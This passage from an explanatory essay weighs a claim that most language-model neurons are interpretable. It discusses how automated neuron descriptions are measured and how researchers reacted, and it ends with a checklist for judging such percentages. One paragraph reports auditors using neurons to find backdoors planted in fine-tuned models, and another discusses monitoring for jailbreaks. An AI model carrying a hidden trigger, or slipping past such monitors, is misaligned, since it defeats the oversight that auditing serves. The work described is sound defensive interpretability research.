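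The hidden-rule puzzles are particularly informative, because the pattern can't have appeared in the texts the explainer used to write the description. A researcher could measure the precision and recall of the finished descriptions on each kind of text separately, without changing their wording. If precision on jailbreaks were half of what it is on web pages, nobody should use the descriptions to monitor for jailbreaks, even if the average over all text hardly changed.

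testingthewaters also proposed a simple standard for usefulness: an explanation should reveal more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does. A description such as "fires on requests about explosives" can be accurate and still fail this standard, since anyone can see that the request is about explosives. The Titanic neuron's link to the next word "boat" has a better chance of passing, because it concerns something the model is about to do.

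### Readable neurons and understood models

*Media Monitor* (2026), a digest on the news site Newsroom America, summarises the reactions that *MIT Technology Review* gathered in October, before the companion paper came out. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

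Potts's objection is somewhat weaker now that the companion paper has reported measurements. Hilton's is harder to assess, because it isn't obvious how anyone would measure 0.01% of a model's workings. But his figure and the 90% could both be roughly right. Someone might know what 90% of the neurons respond to and still be able to explain almost none of the model's behaviour, because they don't know how a few hundred thousand neurons together lead to one answer and not another.

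According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far. He said the news was neither unlimited nor a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. This concession matters because, if a model stores important information the way the imagined binary code stored the day of the week, a researcher could describe when each neuron fires and still miss what the group represents.

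A more practical test of the descriptions is whether someone can use them. In Part 2 of their study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap tried to detect harmful text with neurons from open models, without additional training or labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their top passages, their automated descriptions and the words the J-lens associated with their outputs.

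The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison with keyword search matters more here because it shows that the neurons carried information beyond the obvious words in the text, and that people or agents could find the right neurons by reading about them. The result doesn't show how much the automated descriptions helped, though, because the agent also had the passages and the output words.

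It isn't evidence that 90% of neurons are interpretable either. If only 1% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were interpretable, there would still be more than 4,500 to choose from, which might be enough to build a good detector. To test the 90% claim, a researcher would choose neurons at random, turn each one's description into a detection task and report the share that succeed.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons' output vectors to steer the models, which worked about as well as trained methods. In another experiment, they compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had known hidden flaws, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it sees a particular trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find these flaws. So even a partly reliable set of descriptions can be useful, provided that other evidence confirms what it suggests.

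### Questions to ask of any such percentage

1. **What does it count?** If 90% of poles have one main job, the share of neurons with one main job at each pole could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on whether the difficult poles tend to belong to the same neurons. A plain count also gives a pole that hardly affects the model as much weight as one that it relies on constantly.

2. **How strong does a firing have to be?** The best answer gives the percentage at several cut-offs, with the share of total activation above each. A figure that stays near 90% as the cut-off falls is much more convincing than one that drops to 50%.

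3. **What did a unit have to do to pass?** Having a describable theme, having a description that predicts new firings and having a known effect on the output are different achievements. Few units have undergone tests of all three.

4. **How often would the judge pass a unit that doesn't qualify?** Suppose a judge correctly passes a share s of the units with one job and wrongly passes a share f of the others. Then the true share is (reported share − f) / (s − f). With s at 95% and f at 30%, a reported 90% corresponds to a true share of about 92%, because the judge also misses some units that do qualify. With f at 80%, it corresponds to only 67%. Mixtures of two neurons' examples can supply f, and Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers also include baselines from randomised networks routinely.

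5. **How many units did the researchers examine, and how did they choose them?** If 97 of 100 randomly chosen poles passed, the true share could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. If someone picked the poles because they looked interesting, no such range applies. A sample from a few layers may also be unrepresentative of the others.

6. **Which texts did they use?** The answer should separate the texts that suggested the descriptions from those that tested them, and give results for unusual text as well as web pages.

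7. **What is in the remainder?** In a model with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B, 2–4% of poles would be between about 18,000 and 37,000. If they were scattered evenly and had little effect, leaving them unexplained might do little harm. If they were concentrated in the neurons that a model uses for reasoning, or for deciding whether to refuse a request, the other 96% could be readable and an auditor would still be missing the part that mattered.
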